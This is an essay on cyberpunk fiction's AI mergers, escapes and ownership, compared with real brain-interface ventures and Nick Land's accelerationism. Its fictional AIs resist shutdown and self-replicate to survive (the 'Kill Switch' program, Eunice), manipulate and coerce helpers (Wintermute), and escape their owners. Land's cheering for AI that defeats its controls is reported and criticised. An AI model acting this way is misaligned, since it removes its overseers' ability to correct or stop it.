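Some plots combine copying a person with joining an AI. In *True Names*, Erythrina is moving her personality into a security program that had a purpose of its own, so she may be doing both. Virek hoped to do both in *Count Zero*.

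| Ending | Who consents? | Whose goals survive? | What happens to everyone else? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute and Neuromancer | Wintermute seeks it, Neuromancer resists | Wintermute gets its merger, and the new mind has its own interests | Life goes on much as before | No, though the new mind later breaks apart |
| Daedalus and Icarus in *Deus Ex* | Apparently neither | Helios wants to run the world well, which neither owner planned | Helios offers to govern them | No, but Denton can destroy Helios |
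| Kusanagi and the Puppet Master (1995 film) | The Puppet Master proposes it, Kusanagi never explicitly agrees | Its wish for offspring, perhaps some of hers | They will share the network with the offspring | No |
| Denton and Helios | Both | Helios's plan, with Denton's understanding of people | The new being rules them | Nobody has the power |
| Angie and Bobby in the aleph | Bobby chose to connect, Angie's choice is less clear | Their own | Almost nothing | No, their bodies are dead |

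All of these mergers happen without the consent of anyone outside them. When a human joins an AI, the AI has the more definite plan. The Puppet Master wants descendants and Helios wants to govern, while Kusanagi and Denton have no comparable project. The aleph ending is the least troubling for the rest of the world, mainly because the two people inside it want so little from anyone else.

### Why writers like it

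A merger ends the plot without a victor. Defeating the AI would restore the old order, which cyberpunk writers rarely admire, while letting it win would require the writer to describe life under its rule.

Ending with a merger also lets the writer stop before having to show the new mind doing anything very intelligent. Vinge ran into the difficulty of writing such a mind early in his career, when he proposed a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. As Vinge recalled it, Campbell answered, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Gibson gives the merged mind in *Neuromancer* one short conversation. Oshii's film ends with Kusanagi looking out over the city, and the first *Deus Ex* ends before it shows Helios governing.

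Because the stories end there, they can't show whether joining the two sides removed the conflict or just hid which side had won.

### Altman, Musk and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known case for a real merger in *The Merge* (December 2017). He argued that superhuman AI is coming unless humanity destroys itself first. Because two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, he wrote, people and machines should become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he described, humans serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

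Altman used the word "merge" very loosely. People might put electrodes in their brains or just become close friends with a chatbot, and he thought the process had started because phones and social media feeds already steered people's behaviour. These examples do little to support his argument, since he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, which does not suggest a partnership of equals. He also wrote that the process probably can't be stopped. The commentary *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) observes that people who want to push past human limits almost always speak of fate in this way. Describing a merger as inevitable makes it easy to avoid asking who agreed to it.

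By 2025 Altman expected a slower merger. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* says that "the merge happens slowly", a line quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. He imagined fast brain-computer interfaces among the breakthroughs of the 2030s and guessed that at least some people would "plug in" while many others lived much as before.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build such an interface. He explained his reasoning to the writer Tim Urban, who published it in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk feared that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people like house cats. In his view, anyone with a phone was already partly a cyborg, but the connection was very slow because people type with their thumbs. He thought that with a fast enough link, AI could become a third layer of the mind. The cortex, which does most of our reasoning, already works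 well with the older and much less intelligent limbic system, which drives hunger and emotion, and hardly anyone wants to lose either. Musk hoped AI would work with both in the same way. He also hoped that if very many people had it, no single person or company would have overwhelming power.

Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed cites reports that valued it at roughly $850 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that brain interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Altman runs OpenAI and Musk controls the developer of the Grok models, so both men help build the AI that they say people will need to keep up with.

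Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its first idea is to add proteins to neurons so that their activity shows up better on ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the head, compared with a few millimetres for the electrodes in current implants. The company hasn't explained how it would get the proteins into the neurons. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, a co-founder, expects the work to take many years. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which tracks money raised by brain-interface companies, still listed only the original round for Merge Labs in late November, and $1.24 billion for Neuralink.

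### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink's users are people with paralysis or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The first, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024. In *The Merge*, a *LIFE* cover story, Vance reports that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. Vance describes AI as fused into Arbaugh's brain, which overstates what the implant does. It lets him move a cursor, play chess and send messages. Software interprets signals from his motor cortex, but any chatbot he consults is still on the computer.

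The number of users is small but growing. Reuters puts it at 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, and by November Neuralink counted more than 30. That month the company said that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study normally needed before a company can apply to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

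China has more patients, spread over several companies. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) counts about 120 people who have had a working device in place for over a month. In March 2026 Chinese regulators approved an implant from Neuracle, the first invasive brain interface to go on sale anywhere. It controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grip things. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by November.

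The best results are in speech. A patient tries to talk, and software turns the brain activity behind the attempt into words:

| Team | Speed | Accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 23.8 percent of words wrong | One patient |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 words a minute | Not comparable | One patient |
| University of California, Davis, 2026 | Not comparable | About 99 percent | One patient, over 3,800 hours at home |
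| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 words a minute | 5.8 percent of words wrong | One patient, first week |

The Chinese business site Huxiu, which compares the four teams, notes that Neuralink has not published a full paper, so outsiders can't tell whether 75 words a minute is an average or a peak, or whether the patient chose the sentences. The Davis result may be more important, because the patient used the system at home for 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he can also work full time with it and doesn't need researchers present.

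The Russian site SecurityLab reports a Neuralink record of 11.32 bits per second for cursor control in October 2026. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. An able-bodied person using a mouse manages roughly the same rate. Dictating a 100,000-word novel at 75 words a minute would take about 22 hours, while a current language model can read one in well under a minute.

These devices restore abilities that most people already have. They detect attempts to move or speak, but not what a person values. Retinal implants and some experimental devices send simple sensations into the nervous system, but they cannot send ideas.

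### Would a faster link help people keep up?

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that humans should try to merge with AI. It says people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without "the accelerated fusion of man and machine", and that the alternative, strict limits on AI, would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom was sceptical of brain implants. He warned that surgery risks infection and bleeding, and doubted that healthy people would gain much, since they can already read a screen. The eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second. Making sense of that data is harder, and improving this ability would mean upgrading nearly the whole brain. Bostrom argued that anyone who could build such an upgrade would already have a human-level AI, and could run it on a computer outside the body.

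The founders have answers to some of this. Merge Labs wants to remove the need for surgery. Musk largely agrees that information gets into the brain quickly enough, but says it gets out too slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think the output is slow because thinking is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they reviewed typing, speaking, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes, and found that people make decisions at around 10 bits per second in all of them. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about the same rate, so they suggest he use a telephone instead.

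An interface might get around this limit by using thoughts that a person hasn't yet turned into decisions. The start-up Conduit is trying this with sensors outside the head. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a morning there in 2027. She glances at some charts while wearing a headband, and a model turns her vague confusion into clear instructions and sends them to her AI agent every ten seconds. While she makes coffee and thinks about lunch with a job candidate, the agent decides she would probably like another chart updated.

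This would be a pleasant way to work, and Bashkansky calls such AIs a "joyful extension of you". But she keeps up because she no longer makes some of the decisions herself. The model has written her instructions, and the agent has chosen one of her tasks.

### Would the human part still be in charge?

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis took this worry to its extreme in *The Artilect War* (2005). He expected that a grain of advanced computing material would vastly outthink a human brain. He argued that a mother who added one to her baby's head would have replaced her child with a machine in human form.

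Musk's comparison with the limbic system is the natural reply, because the slower part of the mind does keep a good deal of control there. But the two parts evolved together, and both die if the body dies. An AI in a data centre doesn't depend on its user's survival in this way, and connecting the two by cable wouldn't change that.

In *Neuromancer*, Marie-France Tessier plans almost the same thing for her family, with the humans as the limbic system and the AIs making the decisions. She died before anyone could see whether it worked. In *Deus Ex: Invisible War*, Chad Dumier raises de Garis's objection, insisting that nothing of Denton's mind survived the merger.

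A slower partner can stay in charge of a faster one, as the owner of a firm does with expert employees. The owner must understand enough to refuse bad advice and be able to dismiss the experts. A person who has merged with an AI may be unable to do either if the AI helps form the judgement they would use to refuse its advice or dismiss it.

### A link doesn't make two minds agree

Altman's argument works only if the merged partners want the same things, but connecting two minds only lets them exchange signals. In *We're not in the merge*, a reply to Altman's essay, Hudson (2017) noted that it "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If engineers know how to build an AI that wants this, they can presumably build one that treats people well without a merger. If they don't, the link gives an AI with other goals a route into people's heads.

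Bob Page makes exactly this mistake in *Deus Ex* when he assumes that a merger with Helios would serve his own wishes.

Supporters could answer that an AI might learn what people really want more accurately from brain signals than from the ratings companies now collect. That may be the most promising version of the idea, since it would help align the AI without requiring anyone to merge with it. It would also require devices that can read values, which today's implants are far from able to do.

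Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* raises a separate objection, that even Altman's good outcome means the end of our species. This is a serious objection to copying people into computers and letting their bodies die. It is much weaker against an implant, since Arbaugh, who has one, is obviously still human.

### The people who don't merge

A few hundred people with implants could not protect eight billion from a hostile AI. If the technology works but stays expensive, everyone else would have to deal with both powerful AIs and a small group of enhanced people. Most of the merger endings have the same problem, because one person joins the AI and the public has to live with the result.

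Musk and Merge Labs both hope to reach the general population. If they succeed, refusing augmentation may become difficult. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes an expectation in the industry that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Even without a law requiring it, a worker whose colleagues all have implants may feel that she has no choice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

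*Invisible War* has both problems in turn, since Denton first merges alone and then plans to connect everyone.

### Hacking, and the order of events

A connected brain is also open to attack, which is the premise of ghost hacking. Real evidence for such attacks is modest so far. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Ivan Martinovic and colleagues put a cheap headset on volunteers and showed them pictures such as bank cards, places and digits. The brain reacts slightly differently to something familiar. By watching for this difference, the researchers cut their uncertainty about the volunteers' private information by about 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing.

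A device that only reads signals can leak secrets, but it can't plant false memories such as the refuse collector's family. Engineers could keep to such devices, encrypt the data and add a physical off switch. A full merger would also have to send signals into the brain, so the features that would make it useful to Altman or Musk are the ones an attacker would want. The technology might also be hard to remove. Surgeons can take out an electrode, but nobody knows how to remove a gene therapy that has spread through the brain.

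Timing is another difficulty, because Merge Labs has years of basic research ahead of it and AI is improving much faster than implants. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that people will connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, joined the start-up Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense's system would use nanoparticles that people snort, with no surgery. Even if such a product works, superhuman AI may well arrive first.

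A superhuman AI could probably speed up the neuroscience, but people would then be trusting it to design the device in their heads, so they would have to know the AI was safe before merging with it. Case takes a similar risk in *Neuromancer* when he has the nerve operation that Wintermute arranges, and he learns about the toxin sacs only afterwards.

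## William Gibson's later AI fiction and his remarks on real AI

William Gibson kept writing about AIs after *Neuromancer* and its sequels, and interviewers have asked him about real ones for much of his career. His later AIs are more likeable than Wintermute and are made partly from human material. His remarks on real AI matter because many readers treat *Neuromancer* as a forecast, and he says it wasn't one.

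### What he knew in the early 1980s

Gibson knew very little about computers when he wrote *Neuromancer*. In a 2011 interview, he says the only ones he had seen were as big as the side of a barn. He needed a new setting because the spaceship, where science fiction was usually set, didn't interest him. Passing a video arcade in Vancouver, he noticed that the children seemed to want to be inside the games. Then he saw a bus-stop poster for an Apple computer not much bigger than a modern laptop, and decided that everyone would own one and want to live in it. Some hobbyists in Seattle had also told him about the internet, which they made sound duller than ham radio.

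Gibson tried "infospace" and "dataspace" before "cyberspace", and he had the word before he had a clear idea of what it meant. He then invented things that could happen there, but he thinks little except the word has lasted. According to *(Re)Examining William Gibson* (Frelik and Krawczyk-Łaskarzewska, 2018), the Danish artist Susanne Ussing and the architect Carsten Hoff coined the word about fifteen years before his 1982 story. In *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"* (Kluger, 2020), Gibson says he learned only later that a Scandinavian artist had already used it.

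Computer experts told Gibson there would never be enough bandwidth for cyberspace. He barely knew what bandwidth was, but he didn't see how they could be so sure, so he ignored the objection and turned out to be right.

He also had a practical reason for making the book a burglary story, since he wanted a familiar pulp plot to carry readers through the strangeness. An AI that needs thieves to free it suits such a plot very well, and he doesn't describe the idea as a conclusion about machines. He says that by the time he finished, he didn't care what the book meant and wasn't sure it made sense as a story.

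Gibson may have exaggerated his ignorance, since he was recalling all this nearly thirty years later and an ignorant author who stumbles on the future makes a good story. But the hackers who compiled the Jargon File also complained about his ignorance, which supports his account of it.

### Rei Toei

Gibson's second trilogy is set only a few years ahead of the 1990s, partly in a shantytown on San Francisco's earthquake-damaged Bay Bridge. In its middle novel, *Idoru* (1996), the rock star Rez announces that he will marry Rei Toei, a Japanese pop idol who exists only as software and appears to others as a hologram. His worried staff hire Colin Laney, a researcher with a gift for seeing patterns in huge amounts of data.

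Laney expects Rei to be a blend of famous faces. When he looks at her, he falls into the sort of vision he normally has in front of a screen, because so much information lies behind her face. Kuwayama, who speaks for the company that made her, calls her components "desiring machines" and describes them as collections of people's desires. The phrase comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. *Stand Alone Complex* later used it as the title of the episode in which Kusanagi withdraws the Tachikomas.

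Rei's audience has therefore helped to create her, and she keeps changing as she meets people. It is hard to tell how much of her wish to marry Rez is her own. An idol made from other people's longings might want whatever her admirers want her to, though a human pop star could have the same problem.

In *All Tomorrow's Parties* (1999), Rei has left Rez and travels in a portable projector. Laney, now ill and living in a cardboard shelter in a Tokyo station, foresees a huge change in the world. The literary scholar Lil Hayes, in Frelik and Krawczyk-Łaskarzewska's collection, emphasises Laney's belief that history is dead and has become stored data that people can manipulate. Cody Harwood, a public relations magnate, also foresees the change and means to control it. With his backing, a worldwide chain of convenience stores installs machines that can reproduce solid objects from a distance. When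 the machines start up, Rei steps out of one in every store, now with a human body.

This escape goes further than Wintermute's in one way, because Rei gets many bodies at once, all unauthorised. Readers learn almost nothing about what she does next. Gibson told Kluger that this is the ending he would rewrite. He said he had in effect written "and it happens" at a time when he had a lot going on in his life, and that he would now take a two-month break and rework the last thirty pages. Most merger endings stop just as early, but Gibson has admitted that he should have taken this one further.

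### A murderous AI for television

Between those two novels, Gibson co-wrote "Kill Switch", an episode of *The X-Files* broadcast in February 1998. His co-author was Tom Maddox, who had given him the term ICE. In the episode, a program on the internet learns that its creator has a virus that could destroy it. The program sends anonymous tips that bring drug dealers and federal marshals to the diner where he is sitting, and he dies in the shooting. It also attacks its pursuers with an orbital weapon. At the end, a programmer named Esther Nairn copies her mind into the program.

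This AI protects itself much as Wintermute does, by getting people to do the work without knowing why, so Gibson had not simply come to think of AIs as friendly. He seems to have written whatever kind of AI each story needed, and an hour-long television episode about two FBI agents needed something for them to pursue.

### Eunice

*Agency* (2020) has a more developed AI character. Verity Jane, an "app whisperer" who is good at testing new software, takes a job in San Francisco trying out Eunice, a digital assistant that speaks to her through a pair of glasses. Eunice is funny and foul-mouthed, and she has fragments of somebody's past and a suspiciously good grasp of tactics. She grew out of a military project called UNISS, which sounds like her name, and was modeled on a real person.

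Eunice soon realizes that the company will shut her down or take control of her once it understands what she can do. She prepares by making money, hiring helpers and sending out smaller versions of herself that can work without her, which the novel calls branch plants. When she disappears early in the book, her branches and helpers keep Verity ahead of the company, following plans that Verity mostly doesn't know about. Later the branches come together and Eunice returns.

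Michigan Public's *William Gibson Says Today's Internet Is Nothing Like What He Envisioned* reports that Gibson thought of the book as a kind of *Thelma and Louise*, with Verity running off with the glasses. While writing it, he assumed Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, and when she lost, he thought the manuscript was dead. He saved it by adding characters who live in 2136, after a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of the population. They can communicate with an alternative past in which Clinton won, and they try to help Eunice and prevent a nuclear war there.

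The novelist Lev Grossman, interviewed for the same report, sees the book as a vision of AI that is in every device and comes between people and reality. The glasses fit that description well, because Eunice sees whatever Verity looks at through them and can add to her view.

### How they differ from Wintermute

Wintermute has to borrow faces because it has little personality of its own. Rei and Eunice have personalities almost from the start, because they were made partly from other people's desires or memories. They also seem to enjoy company, while Wintermute talks to Case mainly when it wants him to do something.

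Eunice's methods are closer to Wintermute's than her manner suggests. Both use money, machines and people to get around their owners, and both tell their helpers only part of the plan. The main difference is that Eunice doesn't threaten her helpers, as Wintermute does with the toxin sacs in Case's arteries. People in *Agency* help her largely because they like her or she pays them.

That makes Eunice much easier to trust, but a likeable AI could also be harder to stop. Case knows that Wintermute is using him and resents it, while Verity grows so fond of Eunice that she protects her from the company before knowing what Eunice is for. Verity's trust is justified because Gibson wrote Eunice as benevolent, but the same charm would have worked for an AI with worse intentions.

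Building an AI from human minds doesn't guarantee that it will be good either. The brains in *Psycho-Pass*'s Sibyl System are all human, and some came from murderers. Eunice, whose mind is modelled on a soldier's, seems to have both a soldier's loyalty and training in deception.

### What he has said about real AI

In early September 2010, a week after the *New York Times* published Gibson's essay on Google, Gizmodo asked him whether Google was becoming an AI. He didn't think it would become one in the sense people had imagined, and he was not convinced that anything ever would. He then asked whether AI might be about something that never sleeps or forgets and is made largely of other human beings, rather than about HAL, the computer in *2001*.

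This is probably his most striking remark on the subject, because developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing. But he was talking about a search engine, and he phrased the remark as a question. A language model is made from what people wrote, not from the people themselves, so it only loosely resembles what he described.

In the 2011 interview he was more interested in technology generally. He said that its strongest effects are always unexpected, and that the inventors of pagers, for example, never imagined they would transform drug dealing. He also said that nobody legislates technologies into existence and that their emergence seems quite random. In *Neuromancer*, by contrast, a treaty has apparently kept AIs from growing for decades, though Gibson was talking about how technologies arise, not whether laws can restrict them afterwards.

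He also guessed in that interview that humanity's "prosthetic memory", meaning its recorded knowledge, had a good chance of outliving humanity. He imagined aliens meeting some descendant of our machines, which would regret that its human ancestors could not be there and offer to show a PowerPoint about them. He said he was unlikely to write that novel.

On 30 November 2015, The Rumpus published an interview with William Gibson about *The Peripheral*, the novel that *Agency* follows. The introduction quotes Gibson from another profile: "I'm not actually predicting the future. I'm generating scenarios." The interviewer asked whether he had been responding to fiction about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to foresee what comes next. Gibson replied that he had let himself forget as much of that fiction as he could, because he wanted to write something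 fresher. He was already writing a San Francisco novel, and noticed that when he described Silicon Valley without exaggeration, the result was much like his earlier books.

In an interview published by *TIME* on 23 January 2020, Kluger asked Gibson whether he envisioned a world partly populated by Eunices. Gibson said he wasn't sure and that even experts were divided. He mentioned a suggestion that a sentient AI was more likely to be a heavily modified human consciousness, in a living human body, with all the capacities of the system. He then said his Eunice-like characters were "really a longing for a better Siri or Alexa".

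In interviews that year he also called the singularity a "nerd rapture" and described the upheavals in his own fiction as "semi-singularities". Recalling his youth in 2011, he used a similar religious comparison, saying that young people in 1967 had expected everything to change in some "Rapture-like way", while he assumed that the world would soon be different but not necessarily better.

In a radio report that Michigan Public carried on 19 March 2020, Gibson returned to the idea of a modified human mind. The reporter summarized him as saying that AI will need "human sensibility" to take it to the next level, but Gibson's own words are more cautious. He says he has met more and more people who think the real change may come from an uploaded consciousness, which engineers would then augment with the AI they already have. (The printed text calls it a "healing consciousness", presumably a mishearing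 of "human".) He apparently had some sympathy with their view.

So far AI has not developed that way. Developers built the strongest systems of 2026 by training software on data, not by uploading brains. If Gibson had offered the remark as a forecast, it would be one of his wrong predictions, along with the lack of mobile phones and the survival of the Soviet Union in *Neuromancer*, which he readily admits.

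Gibson made all these remarks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't show what he thinks about chatbots, companies that train models on novelists' work, or the danger that people will lose control of AI.

### The television series

Apple (2024) announced a ten-episode adaptation of *Neuromancer* on 28 February 2024. According to Apple (2026), it will premiere on Apple TV on 22 January 2027 with two episodes, followed by one a week until 19 March. Graham Roland and JD Dillard created it, and Gibson is an executive producer. Callum Turner plays Case and Briana Middleton plays Molly. Apple lists Mark Strong as Armitage and Peter Sarsgaard as John Ashpool.

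The makers have to compete with forty years of works that borrowed from the novel. In *'Neuromancer' Wants to Be More Than the Book's Legacy*, Carter (2026) quotes Dillard's remark in a *Wired* interview that they can't "out-*Cyberpunk Cyberpunk*". They want to recreate what it felt like to read the book for the first time in 1984. Carter includes *Blade Runner* among the works the novel inspired, but the film came out two years before the book. Gibson has said that he was afraid to watch the film while writing, in case it was better than what he had imagined, and that even the first few minutes were better.

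In November 2026 the Italian site Fantascienza.com reported in *Neuromante, la serie Apple TV racconterà anche la storia* that the series will explore more of the Tessier-Ashpool family's history, at Gibson's suggestion. The headline calls this the story he didn't manage to write. Sarsgaard's casting as Ashpool fits the report, since the character appears only briefly in the novel, as an old man about to die.

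A series that follows the family back in time could easily explain why Marie-France had two AIs built, which the novel leaves open. The explanation would show what the show's writers, and perhaps Gibson, think now, but it would not prove that he had it in mind in 1984.

### How far his word goes

Gibson's denials count heavily against the claim that he foresaw language models or set out to warn the world about AI. In the 2011 interview, he said that science fiction's record of prediction is "quite shabby" and that novels about imaginary futures are really about the time when they were written.

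He also said that writers leave out influences that seem unfashionable, which is a reason to be cautious about what they say of their own work, including what he says of his. When he was starting out, he named William Burroughs, J. G. Ballard and Thomas Pynchon as his influences. He would never have named Len Deighton, though he suspects he learned more of his basic craft from Deighton's spy novels. His denial that he predicts anything is also convenient, because it means nobody can hold his mistakes against him. But he enjoys pointing out that the people who doubted there would be enough bandwidth were wrong.

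Gibson's remarks are much less authoritative about what the books contain. He says he works best in a state something like a lucid dream, so he doesn't have much of a theory about why a story turns out as it does. A reader can examine Wintermute's plan whether or not Gibson meant anything by it. His ignorance of computers makes him a poor guide to how ICE or a mainframe would work. It matters less for how Armitage controls Case or why Molly keeps working for a client she doesn't trust, since those parts of the plan depend on people.

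## Corporate ownership of AI in the fiction and in the time of frontier labs

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* treats the ownership of the AI Wintermute as a matter of company law and describes it in some detail. Later cyberpunk works give their AIs other kinds of owners. Since the 1990s, readers have used these stories to argue about who should own real AI and whether anyone can keep control of it.

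### Who owns Wintermute

In Gibson's novel, Case asks the Flatline whether they have any hope of understanding Wintermute's motive. The Flatline asks in return, "It own itself?" The question is sensible because a machine that belongs to a company would normally do what the company wants. But Wintermute is part Swiss citizen and part company property, which leaves the question unanswered, and the Flatline can't tell the owner's moves from the AI's anyway.

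Taciuch describes Wintermute as an AI that owns its thoughts but not its body. This description leaves out the software. Tessier-Ashpool owns the "original" version, but no character explains who owns what it has since become. The family never tests its rights by trying to switch Wintermute off, so readers don't learn whether Swiss citizenship would have protected it.

Something similar happened in October 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. The company kept the robot, and the announcement had no obvious legal effect.

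It is also hard to say who acts for Tessier-Ashpool. Family members are legally dead while they are in frozen sleep, and there are so many clones that outsiders can't easily tell which generation is in charge. When the Finn and his client looked into the family, they found a "fantastic tangle of powers of attorney". The novel doesn't say that Wintermute uses these powers, but an AI could easily give orders in the owners' name at a company that can do business while its owners are legally dead.

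Gibson contrasts the Tessier-Ashpool family with ordinary big companies. Olear's *Sunday Pages* quotes the passage in which Case reflects that killing a dozen executives would not kill a multinational, because others would step into their jobs. Tessier-Ashpool is "an atavism, a clan", and it depends on a few people. One designed the AIs, another murdered her, and their daughter gives up the password.

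### Four owners

| Owner | What kind of body it is | What it owns | How it loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessier-Ashpool (*Neuromancer*) | Family company | Two AIs and their mainframes | Wintermute hires burglars while most of the family sleeps |
| Arasaka (*Cyberpunk* games) | Security company run by one family | Soulkiller and the minds it copies | Alt Cunningham, one of those minds, returns and kills its staff |
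| Renraku (*Shadowrun*) | Computer company | Deus and the building it runs | Deus seals the building and attacks the man who knows the kill codes |
| Section 6 (*Ghost in the Shell*) | Secret service of a ministry | Project 2501 | The program builds itself a body and asks for asylum |

Characters in these stories usually ask who owns an AI before they ask what it wants. Case first guesses that Wintermute's parent company is behind the scheme, and Aramaki makes progress when he works out which ministry made the Puppet Master. This order is reasonable because the owner chose the AI's purpose, has the right to change it and is the obvious party to blame.

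But legal ownership doesn't give any of the four owners lasting control, partly because of their aims. Section 6 wanted a spy that nobody could trace to the government, so Nakamura can't openly demand his property back. Arasaka took its skills from an enemy, and Renraku hid its kill codes from an AI it expected to be loyal.

The ministry does no better than the companies, which counts against the idea that government ownership would make AI safe. But all four owners are secretive and answer to almost nobody. None of the stories includes a public body with an independent inspector, so they offer little evidence about how well one would do.

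### AI as property in revolt

The English philosopher Nick Land read *Neuromancer* as a description of what was coming. He taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group devoted to French philosophy, science fiction and dance music. Land's *Meltdown* (1994) is a barrage of slogans and invented words, but it contains an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

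1. Since about 1500, trade and technology have been speeding each other up, and every empire that tried to contain them has failed.
2. Markets eventually "learn to manufacture intelligence", so AI comes out of capitalism itself.
3. States, families and other institutions that protect fixed human identities make up a "Human Security System", which tries to keep AI as property. AI will therefore emerge as "a feminized alien grasped as property", with the "Turing cops" already waiting for it, and will have to be cunning from the start.
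4. The controls will fail, and "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

Land sides with the escaping AI. His names for a movement to disable the controls include "wintermutation" and "Kuang contagion", which come from Gibson's AI and the virus that frees it. In one passage he casts the reader as a Los Angeles prostitute on drugs and says "you have just iced three Turing cops" with an automatic pistol. Wintermute kills three Turing agents with machines in the novel, while Land gives the shooting to his human reader.

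The position later became known as accelerationism, after a line in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further with it and "accelerate the process". In another essay, *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources. Wintermute does this literally when it gets a subsidiary of Tessier-Ashpool to supply the virus for the attack on the family's own systems.

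### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

Land left Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. In the early 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a right-wing internet movement hostile to democracy, alongside the software developer Curtis Yarvin. They blamed "the Cathedral", their name for progressive universities, media and officials, for holding technology back. Compact, an American magazine that interviewed Land, argues that he had always wanted to free capitalism from whatever restrained it, and had only changed his mind about what that was.

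The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has listed Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, although Land would deny being an optimist. It also reports that Land believes in what he calls "race realism", and that such ideas have become commonplace in the technology circles where he is read.

None of this shows that Land has changed what any AI company does. Conrad Flynn, a researcher of the occult, claimed on Tucker Carlson's podcast that Land is "huge in Silicon Valley." When Compact asked Land if this was true, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there. Andreessen's list shows that one powerful investor admires him. Investors also have a simpler reason to want fewer rules, since rules cost them money.

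Land has recently adopted Omohundro's argument about self-preserving AI, so he agrees with many AI safety researchers about how such machines will tend to behave. The researchers want to design AI that behaves differently, while Land regards these tendencies as the direction of history.

### A plot as a law of history

Several critics object, in different ways, that Land mistakes the plot of a story for a law. Compact describes his early theory as a mashup of Deleuze and Guattari with *Neuromancer*, *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films. Wark's *On Nick Land* (2017) also traces much of the theory to Gibson's novels and finds that capital ends up as its only agent. Wark adds that Land raises the question of AI as property and then drops it.

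This omission is serious because treating capital and AI as a single process makes no distinction between an AI that escapes from a company and a company that uses AI to escape regulation. Both count as acceleration, even though the owner loses everything in the first case and gets richer in the second, and a government would need different laws to deal with each.

*Neuromancer* is also poor evidence for a law of history because its ending depends on many particulars, such as 3Jane's cooperation, Maelcum's decision to stay and the drive that Marie-France probably built into Wintermute. Gibson could have changed any of these and written a book in which the AI stays in Berne.

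Land explains the resemblance between a novel and later events with "hyperstition", his word for fictions that make themselves real. He holds that they can do so because they come from the future. This explanation makes his theory impossible to test, because every resemblance counts in its favour and any failure can be treated as a delay.

Land was wrong when he gave specific dates. *Meltdown* lists the thresholds through which history is accelerating as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before. The last is one year, so if the halving continues forever, the gaps after 2011 add up to one more year and the series never passes 2012. Humanity survived 2012, which was not an especially important year for most people. Land also told the *Guardian* in 1995 that a really big upheaval was coming in 1996.

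Land did better on the technology. *Meltdown* favours "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks that learn from examples, over systems that follow rules written by programmers. Neural networks have since won almost completely, though plenty of researchers were already working on them in 1994 and Land was taking a side in an existing dispute. He also expected this kind of AI to spread through computer networks beyond anyone's control. But so far the strongest neural networks have needed enormous data centres, and only a few very rich companies can afford to train them.

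A more modest version of hyperstition, in which nothing has to travel back from the future, is quite plausible. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) points out that language models learn from stories about AI, among other texts, so the stories can affect how the models behave. Anthropic has trained some models on specially written stories about AI assistants that give sound advice in difficult ethical situations. The modest version also gives people a choice that Land's theory leaves out, since a company that dislikes the effect of one set of stories can train its models on others. Finn similarly argues that the AI boom as a whole seems inevitable but results from human choices.

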